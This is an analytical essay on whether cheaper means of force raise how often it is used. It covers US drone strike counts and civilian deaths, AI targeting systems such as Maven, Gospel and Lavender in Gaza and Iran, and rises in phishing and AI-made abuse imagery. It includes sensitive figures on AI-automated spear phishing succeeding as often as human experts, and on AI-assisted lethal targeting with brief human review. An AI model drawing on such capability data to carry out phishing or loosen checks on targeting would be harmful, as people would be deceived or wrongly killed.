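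Another wargame in Lin-Greenberg's thesis has this problem in a simpler form. Seven teams had to choose between a crewed plane and a drone for a reconnaissance mission along a hostile border. Six sent only the drone, and one sent both. All seven thought the drone posed less risk to American forces, which is good evidence that they preferred it for that reason. But the teams could not decline the mission, so the game can't show whether drones lead to missions that would not otherwise take place.

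Other features of these studies could distort the results in either direction. Wargame players may take bigger risks than they would in a real crisis because nobody will die, or be more careful because observers are taking notes. Lin-Greenberg's survey scenarios gave every weapon the same chance of success, while a real planner might reject a drone as less suited to the target. The surveys sampled Americans. Neither officers nor ordinary voters make the final decision to go to war, though officers advise the leaders who do, and voters can punish those leaders at the next election. Walsh and Schulzke doubt that the small shifts in opinion they measured would stop a leader determined to fight.

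Comparing countries before and after they acquire drones would give evidence about real decisions, but the results would be hard to interpret. A government may buy armed drones because it already expects to fight, just as governments build roads where they expect traffic to grow. Researchers would need something like the old maps in the highway study, a factor that affected which countries obtained drones but not which were likely to fight. They would also need good records of how countries use their drones. Little of this information is public, which is partly why Lin-Greenberg relied on case studies of the United States and Israel.

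One episode in the thesis fits the prediction of more confrontations and less escalation, although it involved spying rather than an attack. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have flown reconnaissance missions over Pakistan, but it rarely violated Pakistani airspace. In the 2010s it built up a fleet of drones, and in 2017 it sent drones into Pakistan several times. Pakistani fighter jets shot one down that June, and no significant escalation followed.

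## What records of drone strikes show about frequency and harm

The United States first killed a suspected terrorist with an armed drone in 2002. Outside groups have since counted its strikes closely enough to distinguish how many there were from how much harm each one did. In Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, recorded strikes nearly doubled between 2009 and 2012, while recorded civilian deaths fell by four fifths. But recorded strikes and civilian deaths were both higher under Barack Obama than under George W. Bush.

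### Who counts the strikes

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama's covert drone war in numbers* (2017) lists 57 strikes in Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen under Bush and 563 under Obama, most of them by drones. Columbia Law School names the Bureau, the Long War Journal and New America as influential trackers of the strikes. They work mainly from news reports because the US government published very little while most of the strikes were taking place.

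In July 2016 the US government said that it had killed 64 to 116 civilians in 473 strikes between 2009 and 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016) gives 380 to 801 civilians for the same years. Their minimum counts of all people killed, civilian or not, were much closer, at 2,436 from the White House and 2,753 from the Bureau, so the dispute is mostly about how many of the dead were civilians.

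The United States often did not know who it had killed. In "signature strikes", American forces attacked people who behaved like militants without knowing their names, and leaked CIA records list some of the dead only as "other militants". The government says it has intelligence that outsiders lack. But CNA, a research organisation, points out that civilian deaths from air strikes can be hard to recognise when they occur, and reporters who visited the sites found many such deaths. The Bureau's interviews with villagers in Pakistan identified 57 civilians killed in 12 strikes. News reports can also overstate civilian deaths, since the Taliban and al-Qaeda have promoted tolls that are probably exaggerated, according to The New Republic's *Drone Strikes Kill Innocent People*.

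The trackers also disagree with one another. For Pakistan in 2010, New America counted 100 strikes and 14 to 19 civilian deaths, while the Bureau counted 128 strikes and at least 89. The Intercept (2020) reported that when the monitoring group Airwars took over and reviewed the Bureau's Somalia records, its count of acknowledged US attacks was 40 per cent higher.

The safest comparison therefore uses one tracker's data for both periods. The Bureau recorded 174 civilian deaths under Bush and 384 to 807 under Obama. Civilian deaths per strike fell from 3 to between 0.7 and 1.4, but there were ten times as many strikes, so total civilian deaths were two to five times as high. Someone who compared the Bureau's figure for Bush with the government's figure for Obama would wrongly conclude that the total had fallen.

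### Strikes and civilian deaths from 2009 to 2015

New America's yearly figures, which Just Security's *New American Foundation (NAF) Data* sets out, tell a more favourable story. The deaths here are the midpoints of New America's low and high estimates, and the last column divides them by the number of strikes:

| Year | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 57 | 103 | 1.81 |
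| 2010 | 101 | 21.5 | 0.21 |
| 2011 | 88 | 60 | 0.68 |
| 2012 | 106 | 20.5 | 0.19 |
| 2013 | 53 | 23 | 0.43 |
| 2014 | 42 | 5 | 0.12 |
| 2015 | 39 | 2 | 0.05 |

Between 2009 and 2012, strikes rose by 86 per cent but civilian deaths per strike fell by 89 per cent. At the 2009 rate, the 106 strikes of 2012 would have killed about 190 civilians. Rebound was only about 10 per cent, so an assessment that assumed the number of strikes would stay the same would have been nearly right.

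However, 41 of the deaths in 2009 came from a missile attack that did not involve drones. The missiles carried cluster munitions and struck a camp at al-Majala in Yemen, where commanders thought they were hitting al-Qaeda. Excluding that attack, civilian deaths still fell by two thirds, from 62 to 20.5.

The start year matters more. From 2010 to 2012, strikes and deaths both changed by only about 5 per cent. All of the improvement since 2009 had occurred by 2010, and the Bureau's data contradict New America's low figure for that year more clearly than any of its other figures.

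Grouping the years in pairs makes the result less dependent on a single unusually deadly strike. Without al-Majala, New America's figures give 157 strikes and 83.5 deaths for 2009 and 2010, and 194 strikes and 80.5 deaths for 2011 and 2012. Deaths per strike fell by about a fifth, but growth in strikes cancelled 84 per cent of the gain, which is the rebound. An earlier baseline would show even more growth in use, because the United States had already stepped up its strikes in Pakistan in July 2008, according to Long War Journal's *Pakistan Strikes*.

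### The "near certainty" rule in Pakistan

In May 2013 Obama announced that the United States would strike outside declared war zones only if officials were nearly certain that no civilians would be hurt. The previous standard, "reasonable certainty", had allowed for some civilian deaths. The new policy also required officials to show that the target was a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, that they had almost certainly identified the right person and that capture was not feasible.

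Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, used the Bureau's data to estimate the rule's effect in Pakistan. Former officials told them that the government had applied the rule long before the speech, and a statistical search for abrupt changes in the death counts pointed to July 2011. They fitted one trend line to monthly civilian deaths before that date and another to those after it, then measured the gap between the lines at that date. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that other influences change gradually, so a sudden drop is probably due to the rule.

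They estimated that the rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or about 2 per strike. To estimate the total, they assigned each later strike the death toll of a randomly chosen strike from Obama's earlier years, and concluded that the rule had saved 320 civilians. This simulation assumes that the same strikes would have taken place under the old standard. If that looser standard would have led to more strikes, the rule saved more than 320 civilians.

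The evidence for a sudden drop is only moderately strong. When the test allows for error in the trend lines, a drop of 12 a month or more would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time. When Raman and colleagues used four years of data on each side, the estimate fell to 8.5 and the probability rose to 14 per cent. They had also chosen the date partly because deaths changed abruptly then, which makes an effect look more certain than it is. They acknowledge that the most dangerous leaders were dead by then and that the remaining targets may have changed their behaviour.

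The study's averages suggest that civilian deaths fell more because each strike killed fewer civilians than because there were fewer strikes. Before July 2011, there were 5.2 strikes and 11.9 civilian deaths a month, and afterwards there were 3.2 strikes and 1.7 civilian deaths. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, the drop in strikes would have reduced monthly deaths only to about 7.3.

The study found no sudden drop in the frequency of strikes in July 2011, when a new rule made them harder to approve. The rule may still have contributed to the gradual decline that followed.

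### Why strikes in Pakistan became rare

Strikes in Pakistan fell from 128 in 2010 to 3 in 2016, by the Bureau's count, although drones had not become more dangerous or difficult for the United States to use. The Bureau says the reason is unclear. The peak coincided with the surge of American troops into neighbouring Afghanistan, and some of the strikes helped protect those troops. Later, the Pakistani army spent 18 months fighting militants in the tribal regions and pushed many across the border, so the United States may have run out of targets. It also paused strikes for six months from December 2013 while Pakistan tried to negotiate peace.

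Meanwhile, strikes in Yemen rose from 1 in 2010 to 56 in 2012, according to New America, as American aircraft helped Yemeni forces drive al-Qaeda out of territory it had seized. The same weapon was available in both countries, but the number of strikes depended on the local war in each.

The number of strikes also depended on what commanders were permitted to do. In June 2016 Obama gave commanders in Afghanistan more freedom to attack the Taliban, and strikes under the new authority became more frequent. Lawfare's *Annals of the Trump Administration #8* describes how the administration also exempted the Libyan city of Sirte from the 2013 rules that summer, after Libya's prime minister asked for help against Islamic State. The United States declared 495 strikes in Libya in the next four months. It is hard to say how many were due to the exemption, because the request for help would have led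 to some strikes anyway.

### Somalia before and after the rules changed

Somalia is a better test of whether technology or permission determines the number of strikes. According to Sampson (2026), US Africa Command, which runs American military operations on the continent, counted 16 strikes in Somalia in 2022, 18 in 2023, 10 in 2024 and 124 in 2025.

On 30 January 2025 President Trump replaced Joe Biden's rules with those of his own first term, as the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms. The next month the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that let commanders choose from a wider range of targets with less supervision, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*. Biden's process had resembled Obama's, under which a strike in Somalia or Yemen in 2011 and 2012 needed unanimous approval from seven decision-makers,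 including the president.

Approval for strikes had become easier to get. New aircraft can't explain a twelvefold increase, because the United States had been carrying out drone strikes in Somalia since 2011. In March 2025, DefenseScoop's *A deeper look at Africom's recent airstrikes under the Trump administration* quoted an official as saying that drones carried out strikes to defend partner forces "99% of the time".

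The pattern in earlier years is similar. Trump's first administration loosened the rules in 2017. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) cites New America's count of 13 air strikes and ground raids in 2016, 38 in 2017 and 47 in 2018. New America's *So This Is What 'America First' Looks Like* gives 48 strikes under Obama, 219 in Trump's first term and 51 under Biden. Frequency rose, fell and rose again as presidents changed, while drones were available throughout.

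But the war on the ground also changed in 2025. Forces from Puntland, in the north-east, began a major offensive against Islamic State, and the United States supported them from the air. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* counts 132 strikes that year, at least 77 of them against Islamic State. Dawan Media (2026) reports that Africa Command's General Michael Anderson likewise attributed the high number of strikes in 2026 to militant activity and the progress of Somali forces. Even without the strikes on Islamic State, 2025 would have had about 55 strikes, more than five times the total for 2024.

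A more serious doubt is which strikes the new rules affected. Regional commanders could already order a strike without White House approval when partner forces were in imminent danger. New America's *AFRICOM Provides Death Tolls for 2025 Strikes* (2025) lists 14 strikes up to early April, 8 of which Africa Command labelled as self-defence of this kind. Either commanders felt freer to use a power they already had, or their partners were doing more fighting. The new rules probably explain much of the increase, but the exact share is unknown.

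The strikes have continued at nearly the same annual rate. DeCamp reports in *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026) that Africa Command had acknowledged 106 that year by 3 December, which would mean about 115 for the full year. There had been 49 by early April, so the pace has slowed since the spring.

The true number of strikes may be higher. Somali media reported American strikes in Puntland in November, but Africa Command denied them, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026). The same article cites an investigation by *The Guardian* into undeclared drone strikes that the United Arab Emirates launched from a base that also houses an American intelligence centre. If an ally carries out some of the strikes, an American count will miss part of the growth in use.

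What counts as one strike also varies. Africa Command counted a large operation on 25 March 2025 as a single strike, and a defence official said it killed 35 militants. Another operation that year counted as three strikes and killed nobody.

### Missing casualty figures

Since strikes increased from 10 to 124, civilian deaths per strike would have had to fall by 92 per cent to keep total deaths level. A fall is unlikely, because a senior defence official admitted to CBS News that the looser process raised the risk of mistakes and civilian deaths. Garowe Online's *US airstrikes in Somalia killed up to 174 people in 2025* (2025) cites New America's estimate that the 219 strikes in Trump's first term killed 6 to 31 civilians. As a rough guide, at that rate 10 strikes would kill about one civilian at most, and 124 would kill between 3 and 18.

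Africa Command no longer publishes the figures needed to check this. *The Assessment Gap in U.S. Counter-Terrorism Strikes* (Loucks, 2026) compares the command's press releases. One from January 2024 reported that a strike had killed six members of al-Shabaab, the main Somali militant group, and injured or killed no civilians. Releases from August 2026 give only the date, the group attacked and the distance to the nearest town.

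When AFRICOM shortened its releases in 2025, a spokesman promised that its quarterly reports on civilian harm would continue, according to *AFRICOM Says It Won't Share Info on Casualties in Somalia Strikes*. The latest report on its *Civilian Harm Report* page covers the period to 30 June 2025.

The command has cited operational security. Loucks, a former State Department adviser on counter-terrorism, accepts that detailed reports can reveal sources and methods. But he points out that the command published casualty figures for years while withholding details of its units, and that nobody has cited any harm from the quarterly reports.

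The Pentagon's annual report to Congress lists 153 civilian deaths from American operations in 2025, all in Yemen, which implies none in Somalia. But DeCamp's *US Announces Its 91st Airstrike of the Year in Somalia* (2026) reports that *The Guardian* found American strikes on the Somali town of Jamaame killed 12 civilians in November 2025, eight of them children.

The annual report also lists no civilian deaths from American attacks on suspected drug boats, which have killed at least 221 people. Yet officials told a member of Congress that they don't need to identify the people on board before striking. If everyone on a targeted boat counts as a combatant, the recorded civilian harm per strike is zero regardless of who was killed.

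### Whether drones replaced other force or added to it

Even complete casualty figures would not show what the United States would have done without drones. Sarah Kreps and Paul Lushenko, writing for Good Authority, think it is impossible to prove that drones lower the threshold for war, but they see some circumstantial evidence. Between 2011 and 2013, when officials said they preferred to capture terrorists, American forces tried to capture prominent ones only three times but carried out 200 drone strikes, which killed an estimated 1,000 people, including 86 civilians.

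The low number of capture attempts has two plausible explanations. Some targets may have been too remote or well protected for a raid. If they would otherwise have been left alone, the strikes on them were additional uses of force. Other targets may have been within reach of a raid, but a strike was easier. In those cases, strikes replaced captures.

If a ground raid would have killed one civilian on average, then at 0.43 civilian deaths per strike, drones lowered the civilian toll only if more than 86 of the 200 strikes replaced raids. That seems like a lot for a government that attempted three captures in three years, although it might have accepted more risk if it had no drones.

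In Pakistan, the CIA may have turned to killing partly because detention had become politically damaging. Airwars' *The Bush Years* cites a *New York Times* account of a secret deal in 2004, in which the agency killed a militant Pakistan wanted dead in return for access to Pakistani airspace. The deal came a month after a damning internal report on the CIA's secret prisons, and helped the agency move from capturing terrorists to killing them. In this account, strikes replaced some detentions, which had also caused serious harm.

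The case for drones is stronger if they replaced ground wars. Obama wanted to keep fighting al-Qaeda while withdrawing from Iraq and Afghanistan, and drones made that easier. But strikes in Pakistan peaked while he was sending more troops to Afghanistan, so at that stage drones supplemented a ground war. American forces have also carried out ground raids in Somalia alongside the strikes (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Obama came to worry about how readily his officials used drones, saying that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy" (quoted in Raman et al.).

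Drones might also have replaced crewed aircraft, but the available comparisons don't show that this made strikes safer for civilians. Common Dreams (2016) compared the government's lower estimate of about one civilian death for every seven covert strikes with United Nations data showing about one for every 11 international air strikes in Afghanistan in 2014. These were different kinds of operation, so the aircraft may not be the reason for the gap. The Bureau's figures for 2016 show almost no gap, with one civilian death for every 9 to 14 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and one for every 10 to 16 in Afghanistan. Drones were also carrying out many of the Afghan strikes by then, so neither comparison isolates the effect of replacing crewed aircraft with drones.

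Additional strikes can also prevent harm. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* estimates that the drone programme in Pakistan reduced insurgent violence in the affected area by 9 to 13 attacks and 51 to 86 casualties a month. In the year before the programme, the area had about 21 attacks and 100 casualties a month. The damage from the strikes was too small to explain the whole reduction, much of which the study attributes to militants changing their behaviour because they expected to be hit.

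If the estimate is right, the programme may have prevented more harm in that area than it caused, since strikes in Pakistan before July 2011 killed about 12 civilians a month. But the estimate covers only that area, and militants who left for Afghanistan or other parts of Pakistan may have carried out attacks there instead.

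## AI target selection and the number of strikes

Before an air force can bomb a target, someone has to find it and get it approved. Drones removed the danger to pilots, but analysts still had to search video, satellite images and intercepted calls, and this work could limit how long a bombing campaign lasted. Intelligence officers quoted in +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'* said that the Israeli air force ran out of worthwhile targets in Gaza after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. AI greatly reduces the staff time needed for each target.

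### From raw data to an approved strike

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) lists the steps US Army units practise for striking targets. Soldiers find possible targets, identify and locate them, rule out those they may not lawfully attack, rank the rest, assign each one to a unit with a suitable weapon, and fire. Commanders have to approve the strike, and analysts check the damage afterwards.

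Software speeds up the early steps of targeting most. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven puts many sources of intelligence on one map and draws boxes around possible targets in live video. It also suggests which aircraft or weapon to use, and an officer can order the strike from the same screen.

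Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting and the analysis took as long as before, each analyst could handle about 33 times as many targets. Any larger gain would require spending less time analysing each target.

### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

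Israel's army uses a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to suggest buildings and other sites that militants may be using. A second system, Lavender, assesses people. According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), it rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, using signs such as frequent changes of phone or address.

In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, who had recently stepped down as Israel's military chief, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. Sustained for a year, that rate would be a 730-fold increase. But JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'* reports that in November 2022 he claimed only that intelligence now found as many targets in a month as it once did in a year, which is a 12-fold increase. The figure of 50 also can't be typical of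 wartime, since Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in 2014.

The number of targets Israel attacked grew much less than either claim about production would suggest. These figures come from +972 Magazine, apart from the daily rates, which follow from them:

| War in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | About 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266–6,231 | 51 | 103–122 |
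| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The pace in 2023 was two to four times that of the earlier wars. It was highest in the first five days, with 2,687 targets, when the army could still draw on a list it had prepared before the war. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that the air force used up much of this list within days. Two people told The Washington Post that the Gospel then refilled it, so the bombing could continue without a break. The software therefore seems to have mattered mostly because it sustained a pace the army had already reached, though AI had also helped build the pre-war list.

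Reports differ widely on how long people spent checking each target. One officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked, just long enough to confirm that the target was a man. The Washington Post's sources said that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. In a ten-hour shift, an analyst could check 2 targets at five hours each, 200 at three minutes or 1,800 at 20 seconds. At the start of the war, the army also began to require only one piece of intelligence from human sources, instead of two, to support a prediction from Lavender.

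The army rejects much of this. IDF (2024), a statement last updated in October 2026, calls the claim that these systems select targets autonomously "completely false". It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that nobody becomes a target just by being in it. According to the statement, an analyst has to examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer has to approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike after weighing the expected harm to civilians.

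That statement describes the army's procedures, while the soldiers described what happened in their own units. Three officers told Kingsley that their units treated a listing in Lavender as sufficient confirmation. Others said they confirmed someone as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Most of the sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to more than one outlet. But three investigations reached similar findings, and at least some units likely made only very brief checks.

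### Wrongful strikes and shorter reviews

According to +972 Magazine, the army checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand about two weeks into the war and found that about 10 per cent had no real affiliation with Hamas. At its peak, the system marked 37,000 people. If the same error rate applied to all of them, the system marked about 3,700 people wrongly. The army denies that a kill list existed, and it isn't known how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

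Suppose a list contains 1,000 names, 100 of them wrong, and careful analysts catch 80 of the mistakes. The army then attacks 20 people by mistake. If the list grows to 10,000 names with the same error rate, and the analysts remain as careful, the army attacks 200 people by mistake. If the analysts check only that each target is a man, they catch hardly any mistakes and the number approaches 1,000. That is nearly fifty times as many wrongful attacks from a list ten times as long. An assessor who had tested the system on the first list, with careful review, would have missed both the growth of the list and the weaker checking.

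A careful review of the real list was probably feasible. Reviewing 37,000 names for five hours each would take 185,000 hours. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre in the early days of the war. If they had all spent ten hours a day only on this review, they would have needed about two months. That is a long time in a war, but it is a rough upper limit on the time the army saved by checking less.

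The 10 per cent figure also depends on how high a score someone needed to become a target. An officer said that on days when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lower scores mean weaker evidence. If a lower threshold added 5,000 names to the hypothetical list and 30 per cent of them were wrong, it would add 1,500 mistakes, more than there were among the first 10,000 names.

Most of the civilians who died may have been near a correctly identified target. Suppose each of 100 strikes kills its target and three civilian bystanders, and 10 of the targets are civilians. The strikes kill 310 civilians. Perfect identification would prevent the 10 mistaken strikes and save 40 of those civilians, or 13 per cent. Limits on how many bystanders a strike may kill would matter much more.

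### Maven and the size of a targeting staff

The best-known claim about Maven compares it with the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which many consider the most efficient in US military history. Probasco reports that in exercises with Maven, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched that cell's performance with about 20 people, where the original had more than 2,000. The exercises ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, and no enemy was hiding or shooting back.

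Army leaders hope that a unit will be able to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. Probasco doesn't report that any unit has reached this goal. If 20 people split the decisions equally, with only one person needed for each, every person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Other claims are larger and have weaker support. Rudaw quotes Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, as saying that 1,000 targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003 but one person two weeks in 2026. That would be a 650- to 1,300-fold reduction in labour, but Palantir sells the system. Rudaw also cites a report that Maven went from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models. CSIS cites a tenfold gain from image recognition and a further fivefold gain from language models, though the second figure comes from one anonymous official. Together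 these make a fiftyfold gain, which roughly matches the increase Rudaw cites, so the two reports may well have the same source.

Even the hundredfold figure is three times the maximum implied by Cukor's percentages if analysts still spent as long judging each target. Either his percentages were too rough for this calculation, or people now spend less time judging each target.

Staff time is only part of the cost of a strike, so cutting staff time a hundredfold might make strikes only slightly cheaper and hardly more frequent. But a shortage of identified targets can also limit the number of strikes, even when an air force has plenty of bombs. If the shortage exists because there are too few analysts, cutting the staff time needed per target can increase strikes sharply until something else runs short.

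### The 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said its forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The total had passed 2,000 by 5 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Vision of Humanity gives Central Command's count as over 13,000 by 9 April, an average of about 320 a day. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the total reached 13,000 after one month, which would make the average closer to 450. Both averages are less than half the first day's count.

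CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. But Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the attack as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If he meant the number of targets, American forces could already hit roughly 500 a day without Maven. The tenfold figure makes more sense as an estimate of how quickly staff can process new targets. That speed need not limit the first day's strikes, because an attacker who chooses when to start a war can prepare its first targets well in advance.

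American forces used AI in the campaign. Cooper said it reduced work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that people always made the final decisions, according to RTÉ. The Decoder summarises reports in The Washington Post and The Guardian that Maven, which included Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. It reportedly also recommended weapons, based partly on how many were in stock, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike.

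It is much less clear how many strikes depended on AI. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, but "supported" could mean anything from finding the target to showing it on a map. If the system could process 5,000 targets a day, that was more than ten times the average number the United States attacked daily, so something other than the supply of targets probably limited the campaign after the first day.

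A deadly strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab raised doubts about the Pentagon's use of AI for targeting (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). One strike can't show whether AI made such mistakes more or less common. That would require knowing how many strikes went wrong with the software and how many would have gone wrong without it.

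### War aims, looser rules and bombs

Israel widened its range of targets in Gaza before it changed its use of AI. In earlier wars, its officers had mostly targeted senior commanders, weapons stores and rocket launchers. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led gunmen began an attack that killed up to 1,200 people, the military leadership let mid-ranking officers attack even the lowest-ranking fighters. Kingsley reports that these officers could risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, while in earlier wars many strikes went ahead only if officers expected no civilian deaths. According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army turned to automation because its target list had grown from a few dozen senior militants to tens of thousands of people.

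The order therefore created the demand for targets, and AI made it possible to meet that demand quickly. Any division of the additional strikes between the order and AI would be arbitrary. Some people who spoke to The Washington Post think the ease of generating targets also encouraged the army to accept more civilian deaths.

AI probably explains little of the number of strikes in the first few days. Half of the targets in the first five days were what the army calls "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which analysts would hardly have needed AI to find. Intelligence sources said that the army bombed these buildings to put pressure on civilians, while the army said that the buildings contained Hamas assets.

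Later changes in the pace of strikes are more informative, because the army still had the Gospel and Lavender when the pace apparently fell. OHCHR (2024), a report by the UN human rights office, cites the Israeli air force's count of over 29,000 targets struck by 19 February 2024. If this is comparable with the army's earlier count, Israel struck about 14,000 targets in the 101 days after 10 November, or about 140 a day, roughly the same as in 2021. But the army had begun to save ammunition in November, and it had halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat. There had also been a week-long truce, and most of Gaza's people had been displaced, which made the army's records of home addresses less useful.

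A shortage of bombs can reduce the number of strikes while making each one more harmful. By November 2023 the Israeli air force was running low on the kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, so pilots used more unguided bombs. Three intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save the more expensive guided ones. Adding less important targets to the list therefore led the army to use less precise weapons.

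An Israeli order on 8 October also set a daily limit across all strikes, which together could endanger no more than 500 civilians. Officials described the limit as a way to cap the number of strikes, but a military law scholar told The New York Times that officers might have read it as a quota. The leadership removed it on 10 October, leaving limits on each strike but none on the total.

The number of strikes in the Iran campaign has similar explanations. President Trump described regime change as an objective, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and a government with that aim has more targets than one trying to destroy a single factory. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* reports that defence secretary Pete Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement".

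### Whether better targeting spares civilians

The Israeli army told The Washington Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made targeting more accurate. This is plausible for a single target, because an analyst who can quickly compare several sources should make fewer mistakes, and software can help estimate how many civilians are in a building. One officer who had used Lavender said he trusted it more than he would a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Arkin similarly argued that robots would not kill out of revenge.

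However, little published evidence supports the claim. The army's statement gives no error rates with and without the tools. The 90 per cent accuracy in the Lavender check has no human baseline. An internal audit of one language-processing tool found it less accurate than a human officer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia reduced harm.

In Gaza, the harm per target seems to have risen. According to UN data in +972 Magazine's report, 312 families had lost ten or more members by 11 November 2023, compared with 20 in the whole of the 2014 war. That is about 21 families per 1,000 targets, up from 3 or 4. The software may not have made strikes less accurate, since some of these people may have died in ground fighting and looser rules could explain the whole increase. But any gain in accuracy was too small to offset the other changes.

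Carrying out more strikes can make each one less accurate. Officers told Kingsley that there were so many attacks that hours often passed between the check for civilians and the strike. In November 2023 the air force bombed a building seven hours after officers had last located their target, a money changer with links to a militant group. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

Blaise Misztal, of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, argues instead that finding and destroying an enemy's forces faster will shorten the war and reduce total casualties. If he is right, a high rate of strikes could lower total harm even if each strike is no safer. The wars in Gaza and with Iran offer little support for this so far. The fighting in Gaza had lasted 14 months when The Washington Post published his comments, and O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking American forces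 almost nine months after that war began. Slower campaigns might have lasted even longer. But Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies AI in war, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of their strikes with victory.

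## Fraud, abuse images, bug reports and paperwork after AI cut their cost

Courts, hotlines and job sites count the filings, reports and applications they receive, whereas armies publish little about how they choose targets. These records cover acts that AI has made much quicker, such as suing someone or applying for work. Most of the counts rose, though some of the most alarming increases come partly from changes in what people report. Phishing counts hardly changed, although many people expected a large increase.

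The kind of harm varies too. Fraudsters intend to hurt the people who read their emails, while job applicants intend no harm but add to the number of applications somebody has to read.

### Phishing emails

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested phishing emails tailored to their recipients. In the control group, 12 per cent of people clicked the link. The rate was 54 per cent both when human experts wrote the emails and when an AI system did all the work by itself. Human help raised the AI's rate only to 56 per cent.

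An assessor who compared the AI's emails with the experts' one by one would find no additional harm. But the AI took much less time to research its targets and write to them. A criminal who once found it worthwhile to tailor emails only for wealthy victims could now do it for everyone.

There is little sign that criminals did this on a large scale. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examined 6,000 real phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's database and classed 3,937 as targeted attacks. These scored 8.6 per cent for personalisation, against 75 per cent or more for emails that language models wrote for the study. The Working Group's attack counts have not risen sharply either. It counted about 1.13 million attacks in the second quarter of 2025, compared with a record 1.62 million in the first quarter of 2023.

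Both kinds of evidence could miss some growth. People report the emails they recognise as fraud, so the most convincing ones may never reach the database. The Working Group's counts mostly track fraudulent websites, and a criminal can send any number of emails linking to one site. Still, a large wave of successful attacks would probably have needed more sites. Criminals lost a source of free web addresses when Freenom closed, and a language model can't replace it. They still need a way to turn stolen passwords into money.

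### AI-made images in the abuse counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it taken down. It has published several figures for AI-made material, and they give very different impressions of how fast it is growing:

| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,440 | 265 times as many |
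| AI-made images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Reports that contained realistic AI-made material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| All confirmed reports, AI-made or not | 291,730 | 312,030 | Up 7% |

The video figures and the totals for all reports come from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The combined count comes from IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives the number of reports with AI-made material, though one report can contain many images.

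If the first two rows use the same definitions, the number of AI-made still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600. Some offenders may have switched from images to videos once the tools could produce them, in which case some of the new videos replaced still images. The counts also depend on where analysts look. That could partly explain the change in still images, but the growth in videos is much too large for it to be the main cause.

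Only about one in 640 confirmed reports included AI-made material, so it can't explain much of the 7 per cent rise in confirmed reports. The harm may be greater than that share suggests, because many of the AI-made videos show real and recognisable children, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026). Of the 3,440 videos, 2,230 would fall into the most serious category under UK law.

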